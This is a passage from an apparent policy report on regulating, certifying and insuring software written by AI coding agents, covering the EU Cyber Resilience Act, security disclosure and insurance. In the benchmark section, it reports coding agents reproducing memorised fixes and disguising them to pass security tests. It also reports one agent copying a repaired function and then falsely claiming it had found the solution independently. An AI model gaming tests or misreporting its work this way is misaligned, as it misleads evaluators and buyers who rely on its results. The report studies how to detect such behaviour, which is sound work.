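The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most ambitious attempt to require disclosure about software security. It states that digital products have widespread vulnerabilities and that users lack the information to choose secure ones.

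The Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network and that a business supplies in the EU, even for free. Whoever markets a product under their own name counts as its manufacturer. The Act does not cover free and open-source software if nobody makes money from it, although organisations that support its development for commercial use have lighter duties. Some products with their own rules, such as medical devices, are also exempt. The Act does not cover software that a firm builds only for its own use, because that software is not on the market.

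The Act covers online services only in part. In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on where the boundary lies. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, for the Act to apply, the seller must supply software that users run on their own systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, for example, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a web application used only through a browser.

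Patients open the founders' booking system in a browser, so the Act probably doesn't apply to it. If the founders released a phone app for patients, the Act would cover the app and the server software it needs to fetch invoices. Whether the Act covers the same missing check could therefore depend on whether patients use an app or a browser. This is a large gap because many vibe-coded products are websites.

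NIS2, another EU law, sets security duties for cloud services, but generally not for providers as small as the founders' company. Under data protection law, the founders would have to tell the clinics if invoices leaked. Each clinic would then normally have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, and also tell patients if the leak put them at high risk. These notifications help people respond to a breach, but they do not give a clinic a way to compare products beforehand.

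A coding agent that developers install on their own computers is probably a covered product. If so, the Act requires the AI vendor to report exploited flaws in the agent, but not flaws in the applications that customers write with it.

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements start on 11 December 2027. These later requirements include security updates, a list of components and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product complies with the Act. They apply to an older product only if someone substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties already cover older products.

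### Who receives the reports

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker has used, and severe incidents affecting a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its updates. They don't have to report a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds if nobody has exploited it. Researchers found exposed data at Moltbook and Lovable, but the same discoveries in a covered product would not by themselves have triggered the reporting deadline.

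The Act sets three deadlines:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the general nature of the problem and any measures that it or its users can take.
- It then sends a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, this is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour report.

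If a seller learned at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers were using a flaw in its app, it would have to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it released a patch on Friday, the final report would be due two weeks later.

Manufacturers send the reports through a single website to the incident response team of the country where they have their main EU establishment, and normally at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available and gives market regulators the information they need. The website opened on the day the duties began, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Manufacturers must enter each report by hand, and the first release doesn't accept voluntary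 reports.

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that authorities usually won't publish the reports, so buyers see little of them. The manufacturer must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, but has no strict deadline for doing so. If it takes too long, the national team can inform users itself. The team can also tell the public about an incident when there is a good reason. A clinic may therefore get a warning about a product it already uses, but when choosing between three products, it can't look up how many reports each seller has filed.

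The Act will give buyers more information from December 2027, though not all of the information it requires manufacturers to produce.

| Information | Who gets it under the Act | From |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Authorities and affected users | September 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities the manufacturer has fixed | The public, sometimes after a delay | December 2027 |
| End date of security support | Buyers, at the time of purchase | December 2027 |
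| List of components | Authorities on request, others if the manufacturer agrees | December 2027 |
| Reports of security tests | Authorities on request | December 2027 |
| Whether an agent wrote the code | No explicit requirement | – |

The end date of support is worth disclosing because buyers can easily compare it across products and later check whether the seller kept its promise. Disclosing it addresses the risk that a seller abandons an unprofitable product. Buyers would learn more about a product's security from test reports, but these stay in the manufacturer's technical file.

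Reports to authorities can improve security even when buyers don't see them. National teams can warn organisations in other countries, and regulators can see which products to inspect. ENISA must also report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. Werry and colleagues expect the duty to report to increase pressure on manufacturers to fix what they disclose, although the reporting rules don't themselves require a fix.

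The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties isn't among the provisions that took effect early. Read literally, the text therefore allows fines only from December 2027, which weakens the duty in its first 15 months.

### Measured effects of disclosure

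The best-known evidence on breach notification laws comes from the United States, where states adopted them at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) used this variation to compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

That benefit is modest and hard to estimate. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Notification letters may also prompt more victims to report identity theft, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. A law could work by helping people who receive a letter protect themselves, or by leading firms that fear having to send one to improve their security. The result doesn't separate these two effects, and only the second makes software safer.

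Publishing vulnerabilities has a clearer effect on sellers. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) studied how long software companies took to release patches, using records from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If the daily chance of a patch started at 1%, an increase of that size would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

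This study was observational and covered an older software market, and founders with no reputation to protect may respond less to disclosure. But public embarrassment also led Lovable to act in 2025, after a private report had failed to. Confidential reports under the Cyber Resilience Act may have less effect than public disclosure because they put less of the seller's reputation at risk.

Experiments on security labels suggest that some buyers would pay for security if they could see it. Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) had people choose between internet-connected devices that differed in price, functions and security label. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better functions.

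Because participants in such experiments don't always spend their own money, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) designed an online study of 180 people to give them a financial reason to reveal what they would really pay. Participants paid significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. The largest premium was for cloud storage that did not identify the user, and the smallest was for multi-factor authentication, mainly because participants found it inconvenient. So even well-informed buyers may not pay the most for the features that prevent the most attacks.

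These results are encouraging for disclosure, but they come from studies of household devices in which participants had the label in front of them and little reason to doubt it. The mobile-app study by Menon, Sanyal and Siponen was less encouraging. The clinic's manager may be more careful than a household shopper, but would still be choosing for patients who bear much of the loss.

### How disclosure can backfire

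Buyers who compare products by counting published flaws can penalize sellers who look for them. Suppose two sellers each release a product with 50 flaws. One tests thoroughly, then fixes and publishes 30 of them, while the other finds, fixes and publishes two. A buyer who counts published flaws will choose the second product, which still has 48, over the first, which has 20. If enough buyers do this, sellers are better off not looking. Sellers would reduce the problem by also publishing how much they tested and how long they took to fix each flaw.

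The Act's reporting duty has a similar weakness. The reporting period begins when a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers have exploited a flaw, and a seller who keeps no records of who accessed its data may never become aware. From December 2027 manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly, which should make it harder to remain ignorant. Under the Act, reporting doesn't in itself increase a seller's liability, but the seller may still fear what customers will think.

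Early publication can help attackers. In a 2006 study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that patching a previously unknown software flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. The Act lets manufacturers delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the patch, if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. National teams can also delay sharing a report for security reasons. These delays protect users less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch.

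Hosted software mostly avoids this conflict because the seller can patch every copy before disclosing a flaw. But coding agents tend to repeat the same mistakes across customers. At Lovable, for example, a detailed account of one site's flaw could have led attackers to many other sites. In such cases, the AI vendor should warn affected customers before the details become public.

Requiring disclosure of AI authorship could also destroy useful information. If buyers avoided software with coding agents' signatures in its records, developers would have a reason to delete the signatures, and researchers would find it harder to learn which agents make which mistakes. Sellers who feared a penalty for omitting an AI label might put one on all their software, and buyers would then learn nothing from it.

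## Certification of software and of coding agents

A clinic that reads the founders' test report still has to decide whether to believe it. Certification passes part of that decision to an outside certifier. The certifier may check the finished product, the seller's development process or the coding agent against a published standard, and it issues a certificate if the standard is met. Some schemes instead accept an attestation, which is the seller's own signed statement that it complies.

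Buyers can easily mistake one kind of certification for another. To certify a company under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an auditor reviews how the company runs its security but doesn't search its product for flaws.

| Subject of the certificate or statement | Basis for it | What it could miss in the booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Tests of one version | A flaw that the next version adds |
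| Seller's process | Records of reviews, access controls and patching | A missing check that the reviewer overlooked |
| Coding agent | The agent's results on test tasks | A mistake the agent makes in this program |
| Seller's own attestation | Whatever the seller already knows | Any flaw the founders don't know about |

### What a certificate has to cost

By Spence's reasoning about degrees, a certificate distinguishes secure sellers from insecure ones only if insecure sellers find it more expensive to get.

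In the earlier market, informed buyers paid 130 for secure software, which cost 110 to make, and 70 for insecure software, which cost 60. Suppose buyers now pay 130 for anything with a certificate and 70 for anything without one. A seller who does the security work earns 20, minus the cost of the certificate. A seller who skips the work earns 10 without a certificate, or 70 minus the cost of getting one. So the certificate works if it costs a secure seller no more than 10 and an insecure seller at least 60. If it costs both of them 5, every seller does best by skipping the work and buying the certificate, and buyers will eventually stop paying extra for it.

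The seller of an insecure product can face extra costs from failed tests, repairs or a penalty for lying. Repairs are best for buyers, because the seller passes by fixing the product. A penalty has to be large if lies are rarely caught. If regulators catch one false attestation in ten, the penalty must be at least 600 per copy sold to cost a liar an average of 60 per copy. Founders who have little money to lose, or who believe their product is secure, may sign an attestation however large the penalty is.

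### Trust seals that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can be worse than uninformative if bad sellers are more eager to get it than good ones. Edelman found this pattern in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors (*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, 2009). The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same main result.

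The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites and compared those that had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, to those that didn't. To judge which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots visited websites. The robots entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

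Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with email forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's opinion of a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. His figures imply that trustworthy sites were less likely to have the TRUSTe seal, at about 17 in every 10,000, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites.

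TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and its rules set no limit on how much email a site could send. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and all the others had to make changes before earning it.

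Even if a certifier rejects 12% of applicants, the sites it certifies can be less trustworthy than average if untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply. Suppose 10% of all websites are untrustworthy, but 25 of the 100 that apply for a seal are. If the certifier rejects 12 of those 25 and no others, it certifies 88 sites, of which 13, or about 15%, are untrustworthy.

The study has limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors were still wrong to take the seal as a sign that a site was safe.

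BBBOnLine offered a stricter seal and examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with numbers this small the difference from other sites could be due to chance. Few websites joined, and the programme later closed to new applicants. A strict certifier may have trouble finding customers when a lenient one offers a seal that visitors like just as much.

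### Sellers who choose their own certifier

Edelman (2006) also pointed out that certifiers earned a fee for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Evaluations of security products have had the same problem. Common Criteria is an international standard that governments use to recognise one another's evaluations of these products. The seller chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and a national body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Ross Anderson objected in 2001 that sellers would shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Government evaluators did the work under an earlier American scheme, the Orange Book. They had less reason to please the seller, but they were so slow that certified products could be out of date by the time they reached the market.

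A seller can also choose to be certified against undemanding requirements. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 using requirements that assumed a well-managed and non-hostile group of users. A computer on the internet has to withstand hostile strangers, so the certificate could be accurate and still give most buyers little useful information.

In 2026 a similar conflict of interest came up in a dispute over Delve, a startup that sells AI software to prepare companies for audits, including those for SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security, and large customers often want one before they buy. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous author alleged in March that Delve had fabricated evidence and that its auditors had approved identical reports without proper checks. Delve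 denied this, saying that reports were similar because companies start from standard templates, and that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final opinions. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) adds that the founders called the author's posts a smear campaign.

Journalists have confirmed much less than the anonymous author alleged, and nothing they confirmed proves that any report was fraudulent. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Lovable confirmed that it had been a Delve client but said it had switched to a competitor in late 2025, before the allegations. Another client, Wispr Flow, audited itself and found gaps "between policy and implementation".

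The conflict of interest exists whether or not the allegations are true. Delve itself says its clients can pick an auditor from its network. An auditor that gets much of its work through such a platform has a reason not to delay clients or fail them in an audit.

The US accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, some firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms and produce reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Because one such report can look fine on its own, the AICPA tells the accountants who inspect other firms' work to compare several reports, often about five, when they see warning signs.

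A more direct remedy is to stop sellers from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories than auditors under the usual system, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A software certification scheme could copy every part of this arrangement, although software security is harder to measure than pollution.

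### Conformity assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require the manufacturers it covers to show that their products meet essential requirements. Each product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect data from unauthorised access and be able to receive security updates. The manufacturer must test the product regularly, keep a list of its components, fix flaws without delay and give people a way to report them. A phone app that showed patients each other's invoices would break the rule on unauthorised access.

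The procedure for showing compliance, conformity assessment, depends on the kind of product.

| Kind of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, photo editors, most business apps | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine) | An outside body |
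| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme if the European Commission requires one |

Makers of free and open-source software in the two important classes can assess it themselves if they publish the technical documentation. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 90% of products would be ordinary.

A product's class depends on its main function, not on how sensitive its data are. A company could therefore assess its own phone app for patients, although a leak from it could do more harm than a bookmark flaw in many browsers. The company would have to assess the risks, test the app, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which already appears on toys and kettles. The mark usually looks the same whether or not an outsider checked the product, so buyers have to read the declaration to find out.

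Self-assessment under the Act is still better than a bare promise, because the manufacturer has to keep a technical file with its risk assessment and test results, and regulators can demand to see it. If founders had done no testing, an inspector could notice that the results were missing without having to find a flaw in the app. How much this deters false declarations depends on how often regulators check the files.

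Outside assessment has a familiar weakness, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor. National authorities must approve and monitor these assessors under rules that have applied since 11 June 2026. Manufacturers must carry out conformity assessments from 11 December 2027, more than a year after the Act's reporting duties began.

A coding agent covered by the Act would probably be an ordinary product, so the AI vendor could assess it too. The assessment, like the reporting duties, would not cover the programs the agent writes.

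### Voluntary codes, labels and attestations

In May 2025 the British government published a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice for companies that sell software to businesses. Its 14 principles cover design and development, the systems that build the software, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 81% of the software security companies it surveyed had heard of the Code and 48% referred to it when creating or selling their services. These companies help others secure their software, so the survey doesn't show how many software sellers follow the Code. Sellers who ignore it face no penalty, although buyers can write its principles into their contracts.

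The US Cyber Trust Mark has a stronger basis, because accredited laboratories are supposed to test each product before it gets the label. The Federal Communications Commission designed the mark for wireless consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors, so a booking system couldn't carry it. The programme has also had trouble getting started. UL Solutions, which was to lead it, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission began investigating the company's ties to China. A June 2025 executive order kept a plan to require the mark, from January 2027, on consumer devices that the federal government buys.

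From 2024, companies selling software to US federal agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the systems on which they built the software. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew this requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what to ask for and may still use the form.

An attestation to the government can be more credible than one to a clinic because lying to the government is expensive. Under the False Claims Act, companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and employees who report them can receive a share. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without a finding of liability, to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security flaws and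 misrepresented their security. Employees who know what happened inside a company also make a lie more likely to be discovered, but the two founders of the booking system have no employees.

### A benchmark score as a certificate for an agent

Public benchmarks, in which an outsider runs the same tests on every coding agent, can mislead buyers who treat them as certificates, because a model can pass a test by remembering the answer. Compagna reports that Claude Opus 5's secure pass rate in the Agent Security League fell from 46.4% to 32.4% after Endor Labs removed memorised solutions, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 41.3% to 37.4%. The correction would have changed a buyer's choice of the more secure agent from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

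Signs of memorisation include long comments that match the published fix word for word, repeated typing errors, and CVE numbers absent from the task. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, an agent reproduced the original programmers' comments on which file types a browser may display. An automated process flags suspicious solutions like this one, and a language model then judges each.

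Endor Labs also uses some unfair tasks as traps, with security tests that require details an agent would be extremely unlikely to guess, such as a particular choice in the original fix. An agent that passes one of these tasks has probably seen the answer. The tasks don't count towards the score. The reviewers also look at the order of an agent's edits, because some agents first write something close to the published fix and then change it until it looks different.

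Claude Opus 4.8 took another shortcut in a task from Mako, a library for generating web pages. It found an installed copy of the repaired library in the project's folder and copied the repaired function character for character. It then wrote that this copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, but its earlier steps contained no such solution. Of the 182 cases of cheating that Compagna had confirmed by June 2026, 137 involved recall from training and six involved copies in the project folder.

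None of these methods is certain to catch a model that reuses the idea of a memorised fix in different code. They can also penalise an agent for useful recall. A customer repairing Mako would be happy with a correct memorised fix, but the founders of the booking system need code for a product that has no published fix, so the score without memorised solutions is the better guide for them.

Gaming would probably get worse if a certificate depended on the score, because AI vendors would have more reason to train their models on the test's tasks. A certifier could keep its tasks secret or use flaws discovered after a model's training ended. It could also rename and rearrange the code so that a model no longer recognises it, an approach Endor Labs is exploring with the SusVibes team.

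Even an accurate score would not guarantee that the agent's next program is secure. The score is an average over test tasks, but a product needs every feature to be secure. If an agent wrote 99% of features securely and its mistakes were independent, a product with 50 features would have about a 40% chance of having at least one insecure feature.

The customer's framework and existing code may also differ from those in the test, and even the name in an agent's instructions might affect its results. Jiang and colleagues ran one model under two names on ten small tasks, eight times each. It scored 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other on a measure of whether at least one of five attempts succeeds. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a certificate would have to specify the agent's instructions as well as its model. The League gives each agent one attempt per task, so its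 results don't show how often the same agent would succeed on repeated attempts.

A certifier could make a narrower and more reliable promise about the platform on which the agent works. Suppose a database refuses every request for a record unless a rule allows it. The certifier can test that refusal directly, and it will protect the records when the agent omits a rule. It won't help if the agent writes a rule that lets every patient see every record, so someone still has to test the rules.

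### Products that change every day

A traditional certificate, like a clean test report, soon goes out of date when a coding agent changes the product every day. If each change has a 0.5% chance of adding a serious flaw, a product that had none when certified has a 14% chance of containing one after 30 changes and a 71% chance after 250.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this by requiring a new conformity assessment when a manufacturer substantially modifies a product, in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose. An ordinary security patch normally doesn't count. The founders would have to decide which of their daily changes were substantial, and even a small code change can greatly affect security, as the missing invoice check shows.

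Automated checks can examine every change before release. If they caught 70% of the serious flaws in the example, the chance of having at least one after 250 changes would fall from 71% to 31%. The flaws they miss would still accumulate in the product. A yearly expert examination of how the whole product works could remove some of them. The expert could also run newer tools on old code, which checks of new changes don't cover.

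A security certificate can be weak evidence that a program's next release is safe. LiteLLM, which lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface, was advertising a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification in March 2026 when attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys. According to TechInformed, the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and the attackers got in through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification.

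LiteLLM then strengthened its release process and announced a new report, validated by an independent auditor, in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. But LiteLLM reported that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Replacing a questionable auditor with a better one didn't protect the people who installed that version. The attack doesn't prove that the new auditor made a mistake, because a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how a company's controls worked over a past period.

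### Verifying the automated checks

Continuous certification would replace the yearly certificate with a status updated whenever the product changes. Buyers could trust it only if the seller couldn't switch off the checks, choose a weak scanner or show results from a different version. The system that runs the checks could compute a fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code, and sign a record of the fingerprint and the results. A buyer who installs the software could then compute its fingerprint and compare it with the signed one. The clinic can't do this with the booking system because the program runs on the founders' server.

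For hosted software, the company that runs the server could do the comparison. A platform such as Lovable already handles every new version, so it could refuse to publish one that fails and spread the cost of good checks over thousands of customers. But it earns money when customers publish applications, so it has a reason to make the checks easy to pass. Lovable's first security scanner, which looked for access rules without testing whether they worked, would have approved many unsafe sites.

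An independent certifier could test a platform that screens applications for security flaws by submitting some with known flaws, without revealing which ones are flawed, and publishing the share that the platform blocks. If it submitted 200 flawed applications and the platform blocked 140, buyers would know that a pass was only moderate evidence of security. The certifier should also submit secure applications, since a platform could otherwise score 100% by blocking everything. Buyers or a central fund would need to pay for the tests so that the certifier didn't depend on the platform operator's goodwill.

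The attacks on LiteLLM suggest two further precautions. The scanner should run separately from the system that holds the keys for publishing releases, so that a compromised scanner can't be used to steal them. The system that signs a release to approve it should also be separate from the one that builds it, because attackers who control a combined system can sign their own malicious code.

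## Insurance against losses from insecure code

An insurer could do much of the checking that the clinic can't. Before covering the founders of the booking system, it can demand access to their code, test it and refuse cover until they fix what it finds. It can also offer lower premiums to sellers who take more care. A certifier loses little by passing a bad product, but an insurer that misjudges a seller has to pay the claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers could therefore also make auditors and testers more reliable by using only those whose results help predict losses. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents.

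A premium has to cover expected claims and the insurer's costs. In the earlier spending model, $46,000 of security work cuts the chance of a $1 million breach from 20% to 2%. If the seller is liable for the whole loss, expected claims fall from $200,000 to $20,000. An insurer that can measure the improvement can lower the premium by about $180,000, so the security work pays for itself even if customers never notice it.

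### Whose losses a policy pays

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the costs of investigating a breach and restoring data, and income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays when others have a valid claim against the policyholder. Cyber policies often combine the two. Software companies also buy technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, a form of liability insurance for claims that their product or service failed a customer.

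If the booking system leaks, the clinic's first-party cover might pay for an investigation and for letters to patients. The founders' liability insurer would compensate the clinic if the founders owed it money. But a patient has no contract with either insurer, and insurance doesn't create a legal duty to compensate her. She gets compensation only if the founders or the clinic are already liable to her. Suppose patients lose $700,000 in total, and the law gives them no claim because their losses are purely financial. The founders' insurer won't pay for those losses, so it has no reason to include them in the yearly premium.

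### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The next table shows the spending model under three kinds of insurance policy, for a seller that is liable for the whole $1 million and can afford the premium. The premium covers only expected claims.

| Policy | Security spending | Breach probability | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
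| Full cover, insurer can't measure security | $0 | 20% | $200,000 |
| Seller pays the first $300,000 of any loss | $22,000 | 6.7% | $47,000 |
| Full cover, premium depends on measured security | $46,000 | 2% | $20,000 |

An insurer can encourage a seller to take care by making it pay part of each loss, but measuring the seller's security works better. The insurer can also require controls, such as a security review before each release, and refuse a claim if the seller skipped them. The threat of refusal encourages care, but refusing a claim can leave victims unpaid if the seller has little money.

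Adverse selection is the second obstacle. Suppose half of the sellers have a 2% chance of a $1 million breach and half have a 20% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. To break even, it has to charge all of them $110,000. Careful sellers, whose expected loss is $20,000, go without cover. The insurer is left with the careless ones and has to charge $200,000.

This problem is worst when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does. The founders know that nobody reviewed their code, but an insurer that tested it would know more than they do about its flaws. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers increasingly replace questionnaires, which applicants often answer incorrectly, with automated external scans that take minutes. Such a scan can spot an outdated server but is unlikely to find the missing check on invoices. To find that, the insurer would need the source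 code or test accounts, and it is better placed than a single clinic to insist on them.

### Scarce loss data

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but breaches are rare, so an insurer needs many customers to do this reliably. An insurer with 500 customers, each with a 2% annual chance of a breach, expects ten breaches a year but could see four or 16. It would need years of claims to estimate the risk well, and even longer to learn whether agent-written code changes it.

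Claims records seldom identify AI's part in a loss. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that insurers record many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most have no system for tracking them.

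Public records are no substitute. In a September 2026 report for the think tank RAND, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and found that 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). A leak from the booking system would probably not appear among either the incidents or the lawsuits, because from outside it looks like any other breach.

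Past claims may also be a poor guide to losses from new agents. Claude Code's secure pass rate nearly doubled in about three months of 2026, while attackers' tools were also improving. Trout and colleagues propose using technical tests in place of the missing claims data. These tests can rank sellers by how many flaws their code has. But to set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw and how much that would cost, which tests of the code can't show.

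### Correlated loss

Insurance works because one customer's bad year is usually offset by many others' good ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected loss is $20,000 per firm. For a single firm, the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is:

$1,000,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = $140,000

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss across *n* firms is $140,000 ÷ √n, or $1,400 for 10,000 firms. The insurer can charge each firm slightly more than $20,000 and be almost sure of covering its claims.

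Losses that share a cause tend to occur together. If every pair of firms has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes:

$140,000 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of only 0.05, this is about $31,000, more than the expected loss. Adding customers barely reduces it, because only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Even with a million firms, it would still be about $31,000.

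This correlation could arise if one year in 20 is bad, with about 15.6% of the firms suffering a breach that year, compared with 1.3% in other years. An insurer that charges each firm $20,000 collects $200 million a year. It makes about $72 million in an ordinary year and loses about $1.36 billion in the bad one. Over 20 years it roughly breaks even, but only if it survives the bad year, which could be its first. If keeping $1.36 billion in reserve costs 8% a year, that adds about $11,000 to each firm's premium, an increase of more than half.

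Coding agents could raise the correlation between losses in several ways. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses. If a popular model regularly omits the same check, thousands of products may share the flaw. Agents may also choose the same free components, and a malicious update to one of them can reach every product that uses it at once. One court ruling could also make a common practice grounds for claims against many companies, according to Hinton's account of the RAND report.

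In a 2025 scan of Lovable's showcase, two people found 170 projects exposed by similar mistakes. If each project had belonged to a firm covered by the same insurer, and criminals had found the mistakes first, the insurer would have faced 170 claims within days.

A shared flaw doesn't always lead to simultaneous losses, though. Exploiting the booking system's missing check takes a different attack from exploiting a similar mistake in an accounting program, and criminals may never try either. AI tools that cheaply test thousands of sites make simultaneous losses more likely. Nobody has measured the correlation for agent-written software, so the 0.05 figure is only an illustration.

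Spreading customers across different technologies would reduce the insurer's risk. If the 10,000 firms fell into three equal groups with unrelated models and components, and the correlation within each group was still 0.05, the standard deviation would fall from $31,000 to about $18,000. But models from different vendors may have learned the same insecure patterns from the same public code. An insurer that required every customer to use the same AI reviewer could also increase the correlation, since any flaw the reviewer missed would go unnoticed by every customer that had it. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of shared error is why using AI to check AI creates false confidence.

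### Provenance and silent cover

Charpentier (2026), an actuary and academic, applies these concerns to agent-written software in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, an opinion article for the Casualty Actuarial Society. He accepts that studies haven't shown AI-generated code to be less secure than human code. He argues that it matters more to an insurer whether the policyholder can document the code's provenance, meaning who requested a change, which tool wrote it, what tests ran and who approved the release.

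In his hypothetical example, a coding assistant changes the code that checks users' identity. The tests pass and someone approves the change. Months later, a customer alleges that the change allowed an unauthorised payment. Without records, the insurer can't easily tell whether the change caused the loss or whether the company followed the controls it had promised.

Charpentier suggests that insurers ask which coding agents a company allows, whether those agents can change payment or login systems, and whether the company keeps records of prompts, model versions and approvals. Insurers should also ask whether a qualified person other than the one who prompted the agent reviews high-risk code. A person who clicks "accept" may lack the time or skill to find a mistake. Charpentier borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the social scientist Madeleine Clare Elish for someone who takes the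 blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

These questions would give sellers a reason to keep records they might otherwise delete. But these records are more useful for settling claims than for preventing them. The founders could save every prompt and still leave patients' invoices exposed, so discounts for good records alone would reward record-keeping whether or not the code was secure.

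"Silent" policies, as in Charpentier's title, neither include nor exclude a risk. If a cyber policy doesn't mention AI-generated code, the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. It also can't easily tell how many of its customers depend on the same tools, and so how many might suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Hinton reports that RAND also found silence to be the most common position, and warned that it makes disputes over claims more likely.

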